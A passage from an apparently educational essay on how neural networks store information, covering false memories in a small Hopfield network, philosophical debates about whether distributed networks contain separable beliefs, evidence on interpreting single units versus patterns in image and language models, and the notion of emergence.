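The false memory has higher energy than A, but the network can't move from it to A. It would have to reverse units 1 and 8, and reversing either one alone raises the energy.

### The input as a sum over memories

The arithmetic above is complete, but it is a list of 14 additions and subtractions, and it gives little idea of why the network failed. A better account comes from asking how closely the current pattern matches each memory. The overlap with A is

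$$m_A = \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_j A_j s_j$$

The overlap with A is 1 if the pattern is A, 0 if the two agree at exactly half the units, and −1 if every unit has the opposite of its value in A. The overlaps with B and C are defined the same way.

To rewrite the input, first pretend that each unit does have a connection to itself. The part of unit $i$'s input that comes from A would then be $\tfrac{1}{8}A_i\sum_j A_j s_j$, which is just $A_i m_A$. The parts from B and C are $B_i m_B$ and $C_i m_C$. The imaginary self-connection would have a weight of 3/8, since $A_i^2$, $B_i^2$ and $C_i^2$ are all 1, so its contribution has to come off again:

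$$h_i = A_i m_A + B_i m_B + C_i m_C - \tfrac{3}{8}s_i$$

This holds exactly for every unit and every pattern. Three numbers that describe the whole pattern, together with the unit's own signs and state, replace the seven weights and the states of the seven other units.

When the network is in state A, the overlaps are 1, 0 and 0. Each unit's input is therefore 5/8 of its correct value, and A is stable. Reversing unit 1, which is on in all three memories, lowers all three overlaps by a quarter, to 0.75, −0.25 and −0.25. The pattern still looks mostly like A, but it now also looks slightly like the mirror images of B and C. For the two units that matter, the equation gives

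$$h_1 = 0.75 - 0.25 - 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625$$
$$h_8 = -0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.125$$

A outweighs B and C at unit 1. At unit 8, B and C both push towards switching on. A's apparent advantage of 0.75 is too high because the overlap with A counts unit 8's own state, which is not part of its input. Once the last term corrects for this, B and C narrowly outweigh A.

Switching unit 8 on changes the overlaps to 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the first three terms of the equation add up to half of $A_i - B_i - C_i$. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 can't add up to zero, so this half is always at least 0.5 in size, which is more than the 0.375 that the last term can take away. Every unit therefore keeps the sign of $A_i - B_i - C_i$, and together these signs are the false memory. The false memory is a majority vote among A, the mirror image of B and the mirror image of C, and it differs from each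 of them at two units.

Units 1 and 8 have no special roles as trigger and weak point. An initial error at unit 2 puts unit 7 at risk in the same way, an error at unit 3 puts unit 6 at risk, and an error at unit 4 puts unit 5 at risk. In each case, the vulnerable unit is the one that has the opposite sign to the unit with the initial error in all three memories. Each pair also works in reverse, so any of the eight units can be the source of the problem or the unit at risk. The outcome depends on how the signs of the three memories line up at each unit, how far the whole pattern overlaps with each memory, and the order of updating, which the equation does not determine.

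The overlaps also give the energy directly:

$$E = 1.5 - 4\,(m_A^2 + m_B^2 + m_C^2)$$

Of the 256 possible patterns, 14 are stable. Six are the three memories and their mirror images. The other eight are majority votes like the one above, one for each way of picking either the memory or its mirror image from each of the three pairs. So more than half of the stable states in this network are false memories, though they are all shallower than the real ones.

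### False memories in larger networks

Hopfield and colleagues also found majority votes of this kind in simulations of larger networks, and gave an example with 16 units. Two of the three memories agree on the first eight units and are opposite on the last eight. The resulting pattern matches these two in the first half, where they form a majority. In the second half they cancel, so it matches the third memory. They compare the result to storing "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" and then recalling "Walter, grey". The association is false but not random, since each half comes from the stored memories.

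Hopfield and colleagues also tried to get rid of such states. They started the network at random, let it settle, and then subtracted a small multiple of the final pattern's own term from the weights, whether or not the pattern was a real memory. They called this reversal of the storage rule "unlearning". In a network with 32 units and five memories, it made false memories much harder to reach and the real ones more equally accessible. At first, about three times as many random starts settled into the most accessible memory as into the least accessible one, and afterwards only 1.4 times as many. Too much unlearning eventually destroyed the real memories as well.

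Larger networks tolerate errors better than the eight-unit one. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five memories, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when up to five units were wrong. Statistical analysis can estimate how many memories a large network can hold before recall breaks down.

### Can one memory be the cause?

The false memory resulted from weights that all three memories share. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that in such cases nobody can single out one stored item as a cause. They use this argument to challenge the everyday idea of belief, in which beliefs are ordinarily assumed to be separate states, each with a content, and a particular belief may or may not play a part on a particular occasion. The paper calls these assumptions propositional modularity.

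They illustrate this with an example about Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about which belief Clouseau used. He may have reached his conclusion from his belief about the train, without using his belief about the hotel, even though he had held it for weeks.

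To show that there are no such facts about some networks, they trained one with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). The network also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable part of it corresponded to the extra statement. Many weights contribute to each answer, and every weight helps to store many statements. They write that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether a particular stored statement played a causal role in an answer.

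Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like these networks, then nothing in the head matches the ordinary notion of a belief. We may then have to give up the idea that beliefs exist, as chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released. This position is called eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues don't argue that human memory actually works like these networks.

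Clark replied in *Radical Ascent* (1991) that finding a cause does not require finding a separate part. A belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency number would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. The test gives different results for the two beliefs even if the same weights store both.

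The eight-unit network lets us apply Clark's test exactly. Taking B away means subtracting $B_iB_j/8$ from every weight. Because the storage rule simply adds up terms, the result is the network that would have existed if nobody had stored B. The input becomes

$$h_i = A_i m_A + C_i m_C - \tfrac{2}{8}s_i$$

From the same starting pattern, unit 1 now receives 0.75 and switches on, while unit 8 receives −0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 = −0.25 and stays off. The other units don't change, so the network recovers A whatever order the units update in. This means B helped to cause the error, so it makes sense to ask whether B played a role, even though B has no unit or connection of its own.

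Removing B also has fairly selective effects. A and C remain stable, while B becomes unstable at every unit. This is close to what Ramsey and colleagues require of a belief when they say that a man waking from a nap might forget where his car keys are and nothing else. Adding a memory to this Hopfield network changes all 28 weights, but only by adding that memory's term. This weakens one part of their evidence, because two networks can differ almost everywhere without that showing that the extra item lacks a separable representation.

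But the false memory depends on all three memories, not just B. Removing C instead of B has the same effect, by symmetry, and removing A's term also makes the false memory unstable.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich raises a more general difficulty for Clark's test. Suppose Clouseau did rely on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly count the belief about the train as irrelevant. Tests of this form fail whenever a second sufficient cause would have produced the outcome in the first one's absence.

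Something similar happens at unit 4 in the false memory. Excluding the unit's own state, its input is 1.125, of which each of the three memories contributes 0.375. With the other seven units held fixed, unit 4 stays on if any one or two of the memories are removed. By Clark's test, applied to one memory at a time, none of them would matter there, although together they supply the entire input. It is more sensible to say that each supplies a third, as their separate contributions show.

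However, no memory in the eight-unit network is ever idle, as Clouseau's belief about the hotel was, and this difference favours Ramsey and colleagues. Each memory's contribution to a unit's input is the sum of seven terms, each 1/8 or −1/8. This sum can't be zero, so every memory affects every input at every update. Even when the network is in state A, B contributes 1/8 to each unit's input, against the unit's current state. We can calculate how much B contributed, but the network lacks the sharp distinction that common sense may require between occasions when it uses B and occasions when it only stores B.

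Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, develops Clark's idea into a tentative account of causation in networks. He argues that any problem comes from superposition, not from distribution as such. The example supports him. If each memory had its own set of connections, even a large and scattered one, we could test B's role by cutting its set. Here B has no set of its own to cut, but we can still subtract its term. Haybron concludes that explanations that appeal to selected stored items are informative and that superposition doesn't undermine them.

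### What the test takes for granted

The test was easy because we built the network and know what we stored. We couldn't have identified the memories from the weights alone, because the weights would be exactly the same if A and B were replaced by $(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(A-B)/\sqrt{2}$, two patterns in which half the units are at zero. We can single out A, B and C only by assuming that every memory consists of +1s and −1s, and even then a memory and its mirror image produce identical weights. Back-propagation doesn't restrict patterns to +1s and −1s or add one term per item, so we have no ready-made list of terms to subtract from a trained network like the one for "Dogs have fur".

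Subtraction can also mislead, because subtracting a pattern that was never stored can correct the error. Suppose we subtract 0.02 times the false memory's term (about a sixth of the strength of a real memory) from each weight. Unit 8's input at the start falls from 0.125 to −0.015, and the network again recovers A in every order. A, B and C all remain stable. The same reasoning as before would wrongly identify the false memory as a stored cause of the error. A successful intervention on the weights shows that the behaviour depends on them in a certain way, but to say that it removed a particular memory, we also have to know that the memory was there.

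Ramsey and colleagues admit that their own networks might store statements separately in some hidden way, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on their critics. Some evidence of this kind now exists for language models. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, discusses experiments in which Meng and colleagues damaged a model's activations and then restored them piece by piece to find which ones mattered for a factual answer. They then edited weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change carried over to rephrased questions, and the model also described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower.

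Budding uses these results to answer the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies held that a system has tacit knowledge of a fact only if one internal factor is responsible for all the answers that depend on it, and he doubted that distributed networks could meet this condition. The word "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in different phrases, so he saw no constant pattern that could trigger a common process. Budding replies that similar patterns may be enough, and considers the editing experiments good but preliminary evidence that some language models meet the condition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) also uses a theory of causation to specify when a system carries out a computation over representations.

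The editing results count against the claim that a trained network can never change one fact at a time. They are weaker evidence about where the original fact was because an edit, like subtracting the false memory, can correct or corrupt an answer without removing anything learned in training. They also leave Clouseau's question open, because a fact that can be changed may still never be idle.

Even if Ramsey and colleagues were completely right about networks, that would not settle whether beliefs exist. Clark later denied that common sense treats beliefs as straightforward causes. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, objects that neither he nor Clark can establish what ordinary people assume by reflection alone. By then Stich had also come to doubt the last step of the original argument, from the common-sense theory of beliefs being wrong to beliefs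 not existing. A theory can be badly wrong about something that exists, as astronomy before Copernicus was about the planets, and he no longer thought there was a general rule for deciding when the things a mistaken theory describes don't exist.

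## Why patterns are described rather than single units

A trained network comes with no list of the items it has stored, so anyone explaining it must choose what to describe. Since the 1980s, many researchers have described patterns over units rather than single units, which are the obvious candidates because they are the parts the designer put in. They have four main reasons. Similar patterns have similar effects, which explains how networks generalise. Separately trained networks differ unit by unit but arrange their patterns in similar ways. A single unit may be no more meaningful than any other direction in activation space. The units that respond most selectively are often not the ones that matter most. However, much of the evidence for these claims comes from small networks and image classifiers, and experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 have considerably strengthened the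 case for describing single units.

### Similar patterns have similar effects

People who learn that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. Hinton and colleagues point out that a network with distributed representations generalises in this way automatically. Storing the fact changes the weights from the units that are active for chimpanzees, and many of the same units are active for gorillas.

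Suppose, for simplicity, that every ape turns on the same three units plus one unit of its own. An output unit for "likes onions" sums its weighted inputs, with all weights starting at zero. Whenever the output is wrong, the learning rule changes the weight from each active unit by the same amount. To raise the output for chimpanzees to 0.4, it adds 0.1 to each of four weights. This also raises the output for gorillas to 0.3, because they share three of those units, while the output for violins, which share none, stays at zero.

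The network now also learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, and training continues until its outputs for all three facts are correct. The three shared weights settle at 0.04 and the weight from the chimpanzee's own unit at 0.28. The output for chimpanzees is still 0.4, but the output for gorillas falls to 0.12. As Hinton and colleagues describe, liking onions now appears to be particular to chimpanzees, though the output for gorillas remains slightly higher than it was at the start. If gibbons and orangutans had liked onions as well, the output for gorillas would have risen to 0.36.

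These numbers depend only on how much the patterns overlap. A correction to the output for pattern $p$ changes the output for pattern $q$ in proportion to

$$p \cdot q = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

which, for on-off units, is the number of units active in both. A code that divided the activity among its units quite differently, but had the same overlaps, would give exactly the same outputs. So for this simple network, the patterns and their overlaps account for all of the generalisation, and a list of what each unit does adds nothing.

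Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, looked for similar structure in a network that had to learn some grammar. The network had 70 hidden units and predicted the next word of sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Every word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or a plural. With each word, the network also received a copy of its previous hidden pattern, which served as a memory of the sentence so far. It trained first on 10,000 simple sentences, then on three more sets of 10,000 in which the share of sentences with relative clauses rose to 75%. On new sentences, its error in estimating the probabilities of the next word was 0.177, compared with 1.92 for treating all words as equally likely.

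Elman then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of patterns varies most. The second of these directions separated singular from plural subjects. In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the hidden patterns differed along this direction throughout the relative clause and converged at the main verb, after which it no longer matters whether the subject is singular or plural. Neither sentence had appeared in training. Other directions separated verbs that need an object from verbs that cannot have one, and main clauses from embedded clauses, although the representation of embedding became unreliable after about three levels. Elman calls the representations distributed because each of these directions involves many units.

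Finding a direction that tracks the subject's number shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses this distinction and points to networks that encode linguistic properties their task does not require. A more direct test of use would be to move the hidden pattern in Elman's network along the number direction and check whether the predicted verb changes.

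Hinton and colleagues themselves raise another objection to the argument. A network with one unit per animal can also generalise if activity spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the gorilla unit and so uses some of the chimpanzee's connections. Many units become active in both kinds of network, and Hinton and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate cleanly. The local network is still distinctive because one unit serves as a "handle" to which it can easily attach an arbitrary property such as a name. The onion example is therefore a good argument for paying attention to overlaps, but it does not rule out a unit that stands for chimpanzees.

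### Separately trained networks

Two networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task need not end up with matching units. Part of the difference is trivial. Exchanging two hidden units, together with all their connections, has no effect on what a network computes, and 70 hidden units can stand in more than $10^{100}$ different orders. But networks can also differ in a way that no reordering removes and still arrange their patterns identically. Here are the activations of two hidden units in two imaginary networks:

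| Item | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| B | (5, 0) | (7, 4) |
| C | (0, 5) | (0, 3) |

In the first network, one unit responds only to B and the other only to C. In the second, each unit responds to two of the three items, so no unit in one network matches a unit in the other. Yet in both networks, A is a distance of 5 from B and from C, and B and C are about 7.1 apart, because rotating and shifting the first set of points produces the second.

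In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell turned this into a method for comparing networks. They measured the distance between every pair of hidden patterns in one network, did the same for another, and correlated the two sets of distances. The networks didn't need the same number of units or even the same kind of input. Networks that had learned to classify colours from differently coded inputs had similar sets of distances.

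Removing units also has different effects in different networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) took 20 networks that had learned the same classification task, removed each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer in turn, and measured how much accuracy each class lost. These losses varied from network to network, and some networks represented certain classes more selectively than others did.

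Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that describes an activation pattern as a combination of a few directions from a large set. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Each run produced 16,384 directions. About half had a close counterpart (within about 46 degrees) in at least 95% of the other runs, but about a tenth had one in 5% or fewer. These unstable directions occupied a region with fewer dimensions than the stable ones did, and this region was much the same from run to run.

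To find out how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs produced different axes for the same plane. This shows that a shared region can be reproducible even when no individual axis in it is. It supports the argument about separately trained networks only by analogy, since all 96 autoencoders analysed the same copy of GPT-2.

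Some units do recur across networks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found families of such neurons in separately trained GPT-2 models. A more basic objection is that the argument depends on what one wants to explain. Differences between networks trained on the same task probably don't explain why they behave alike. But explaining how one particular network reaches its output may require describing the very details that set it apart from the others.

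### Single units and other directions

Researchers often interpret a unit by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and asking what they have in common. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, each of which combines many units. The images for a random direction seemed to have just as recognisable a theme as the images for a single unit. If so, the units are not special, and interpreting them one at a time means picking an arbitrary set of axes.

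David Bau and colleagues tested this more strictly in 2017. They counted the units in image networks that matched concepts people had labelled in pictures, then rotated the axes and counted again. The count fell, even though rotation preserves every distance between patterns and loses no information. If units were no better than other directions, it should have stayed about the same. This is stronger evidence than Szegedy's because Bau and colleagues compared each axis with labels fixed in advance, whereas people can find a theme in almost any handful of images.

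A network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, which encourages useful properties to line up with single units during training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with publicly available weights. Many of the model's units are in blocks called MLPs, and researchers call these units neurons. Each block applies the nonlinear function to its neurons, then passes weighted sums of their activations to the rest of the model without applying the function to the sums. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components with which the model could still make a verb agree with its subject. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when they used neurons as the components than when they used the weighted sums. They suggest that the difference arises because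 the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

Random directions are weak baselines, however, and so are the sums. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) points out that superposition, in Olah's sense, can undermine explanations based on single neurons, because one neuron may then respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Bau's result shows that units are better than randomly chosen axes, but leaves open whether a deliberate search would find even better directions.

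### Selective units and important units

A unit that responds to pictures of cats and nothing else looks like an important part of how a network recognises cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units really are important. They measured how selective each unit was with the index

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

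where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation for all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

They then ablated units one at a time, fixing each unit's activation at zero, and measured how much the network's error increased. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, they removed whole feature maps, which are groups of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image. The correlation there was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on the large image collection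 ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analyses with a measure of information in place of the selectivity index. The original results could have depended on the index, because a unit can be informative without being selective. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit that is fully on for five of them and off for the other five has a selectivity of only 0.38, but it carries one bit of information about the class. A unit that is fully on for a single class and off for the rest has a selectivity of 1, but it carries only about 0.47 bits.

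A better objection comes from *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply from the same year, which argues that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, completely losing the ability to recognise one lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In the paper's tests of accuracy on specific classes, highly selective units were crucial for the classes they responded to.

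Removing units one at a time can also miss the effects of units that compensate for each other. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues found in 2018 that removing several units at once gave different results from removing one, and their results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial after all.

In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing a unit from a trained network shows what happens to a network that learned to rely on it, but can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. So they penalised selectivity during training. The resulting networks mostly worked as well as ordinary ones, and some worked better. This is good evidence that networks can do without class-selective units, but a network that has such units may still use them.

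In 2020, Bau and colleagues provided direct evidence that altering interpretable units can change a network's output. In a network that generates pictures of scenes, for example, they removed trees from the pictures by switching off the units that matched trees. Hu and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to conclude from the selectivity results that single units are the wrong thing to study. They cite a 2026 paper by Dipani and Ratan Murty as further evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance.

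The same problem arises in real brains. In a 2013 study, Rigotti and colleagues recorded from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and short-term memory. Hu and colleagues report that facts about the task could still be read from the population's activity after the cells individually selective for those facts were excluded from the analysis.

Two cells can together carry information that neither carries alone. Suppose a monkey has to remember whether a light was red or green, and whether it was on the left or the right. One cell fires for red on the left and for green on the right. The other fires for anything on the left. On average, neither cell responds more to one colour than to the other, so testing each cell separately for colour would find nothing. But the pair identifies the colour exactly, because the light was red if both cells fire or neither does, and green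 if only one fires. Working out the colour from the pair is an "exclusive or" problem, so a cell that signals the colour must receive input from an intermediate cell.

### Circuits of single neurons

Most researchers who trace computations inside language models have assumed that neurons are too hard to interpret and have looked for better directions first. Arora and colleagues, who work at the research lab Transluce and at Stanford University, question this assumption. On the verb-agreement task they scored each set of neurons, or circuit, by its faithfulness:

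$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right form of the verb ("the parents are") to the wrong one ("the parents is"). For $m_{\text{circuit}}$, every neuron outside the circuit stays fixed at its average activation. For $m_{\text{none}}$, all of them do. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

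About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the preference. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder directions needed about as many parts. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because they used the MLP blocks' outputs instead of the neurons, and partly because they estimated each neuron's importance less accurately.

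The same approach also found neurons for the intermediate steps of a problem. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer and picked out 23 with especially informative descriptions, which another AI system had written. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Weakening the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. They then scaled the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 similar questions. In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

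These results are impressive for single units, but they do not show that the model uses one unit per item. A circuit of two hundred neurons is a small part of the model, but it is still a large pattern for a simple rule. Arora and colleagues say that such circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Shilov and colleagues, at Imperial College London and the interpretability company Goodfire, searched for groups of neurons without choosing a task in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million pieces of text, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. Then they tested the groups on new text. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if the prediction barely changed when they kept the group but removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. They measured the changes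 by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial". Across 8,000 passages that ended in "an", removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, while keeping the six and four more that are active for a wide range of text, gave a median of 0.053.

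A closer look at this group shows why removing units one at a time can mislead. On 100 passages where the group had passed both tests, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 ways of keeping some of the six neurons and removing the others:

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing because the other five make up for it. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore have made all six look unimportant. Other groups have no such backup. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

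Shilov and colleagues found that groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new passages, compared with 3% for random groups. When they required one group to account for at least twelve layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. Most of the groups they classified handled common phrases or suppressed particular words. Only 2.9% handled grammar, although those groups applied to many passages. The method examines only the last position in each text and assigns each neuron to one group at a time, so it probably misses many groups. The evidence so far is that small sets of neurons explain part of what the model does on a minority of texts. Many other computations could still involve patterns over thousands of units.

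### Networks with few connections

If training can line up features with units, a different kind of training might do so more often. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

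One study compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one that predicted code equally well. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers pruned both models to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit is small, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its single units have clear roles. One neuron becomes active for any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the position where the string ends.

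A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far, using the average to estimate the depth of nesting. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 give 0.05. Gao and colleagues inferred that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that this solution is not peculiar to sparse training.

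Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. Even in the sparse models, some concepts involved in more complex tasks were spread over several nodes, each of which also had other functions.

Some of the circuits are also open to doubt. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, while about 10 were enough to reach a similar loss on the ordinary task of choosing "he" or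 "she".

Some nodes also changed their role once the rest of the model was removed. In one pruned circuit, a node indicated whether the first name in the sentence was female, but in the complete model its activation at the final word did not depend on that name. The pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the complete model. The complete model chose correctly between "him" and "her" 81% of the time in sentences with two names of the same gender, but many circuits found using opposite-gender sentences got the same-gender sentences wrong. As the post concludes, these results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training.

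A commenter on the post suspects that recent work on neurons has a similar problem, but has not checked. If a model has enough parts, researchers can make almost any small group look sufficient by removing other parts whose effects happen to cancel. The concern is reasonable, but it probably applies less to the groups in Llama. Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by their influence in the intact model rather than searching for a set that preserved the output, and they tested the groups on new text. Random groups succeeded 3% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how often a group passes by chance.

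Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examine single weights across a model's whole range of text, without pruning. They set one weight to zero, find where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, and the result must hold reliably on text not used to write the rule.

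In Gao's sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a short description that passed the test. The figure was 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training makes individual parts more meaningful, so how much single parts explain depends partly on how the network was trained. Even in the best case, though, most of the remaining connections have no short description that passes.

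### The choice of object as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers tend to decide too early how a behaviour is organised, assuming that it is organised in neurons or in directions according to which their method finds. They propose treating this choice as an empirical hypothesis. Researchers should first specify the behaviour they want to explain, since this determines what kind of organisation the explanation must capture, and then test the neighbouring levels. If they find a selective unit, they should test whether the rest of the population can do the computation without it. If they find structure in a population, they should test whether a few units are enough to produce the behaviour.

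Calling the layer-14 neuron the model's vowel neuron would be wrong, or at least incomplete. Keeping only that neuron preserves most of the behaviour, which seems to support the label, but the behaviour also survives without it. The group of six explains it better, because the behaviour largely disappears when the group is removed and remains when nearly everything else in those layers is removed. In the group that copies names, a single neuron is indispensable, so any adequate explanation has to mention it. For Elman's network, the corresponding test would be whether a few of the 70 hidden units could keep track of the subject's number without the rest.

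The results depend partly on how one removes a unit. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero. In the replication of Gao's work, fixing units at zero usually gave much smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages. The number of neurons a behaviour appears to need, whether six or two hundred, therefore partly reflects the method. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that any inference about a mechanism depends on how one measures it.

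A single unit is worth describing if the behaviour fails without it, no other units can take its place, and its description holds for new inputs. It is better to describe a pattern if the behaviour depends on a combination or an overlap that many different sets of units could supply. We may need both kinds of description for the same network. To explain why Llama writes "an essential" and not "an crucial", we should describe six neurons. To explain why a network that learns about chimpanzees also changes its answer about gorillas, we should describe how much the patterns for the two animals overlap, regardless of which units they share.

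## What it means to call these properties emergent

If the overlap between two patterns explains how a network generalises, a reader might ask whether the units explain anything. Critics made the opposite complaint about Rumelhart and McClelland, saying that they were reducing psychology to neurophysiology, and ultimately to physics, when every level of organisation needs its own language. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and McClelland reply that their approach is "interactional" rather than reductionist. They agree that new concepts help to describe some phenomena, and that we cannot understand or predict these phenomena by studying the lower-level elements in isolation. But they hold that we can if we also study how the elements interact.

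Their example is the hardness of a diamond. A single carbon atom isn't hard, and studying isolated atoms would never reveal that diamonds are. The hardness comes from the arrangement of the atoms in a regular lattice. Graphite consists of the same atoms in a different arrangement and is soft enough to write with. But the arrangement itself depends on the properties of carbon atoms, so without studying the atoms, we could observe that diamonds are hard but not explain why.

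### Resultants and aggregates

The word "emergent" is older than neural networks. McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, quotes the English philosopher George Henry Lewes, who contrasted emergents with resultants in 1875. A resultant is the sum or difference of the forces that produce it, whereas an emergent is unlike its components and cannot be reduced to their sum or difference.

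In the eight-unit memory network, the input to a unit is a resultant because it is the sum of seven weighted activations. The pattern the network settles into is not a resultant. The false memory, for example, keeps only the sign of A − B − C at each unit, although the expression's value is 3 or −3 at two units and 1 or −1 at the other six.

The philosopher William Wimsatt approaches emergence from the other side, by asking when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions that a property of a system must meet to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties:

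1. **Swapping.** The property stays the same if the parts change places, or if equivalent parts replace them.
2. **Scaling.** Adding or removing parts changes at most the property's value, not what kind of property it is.
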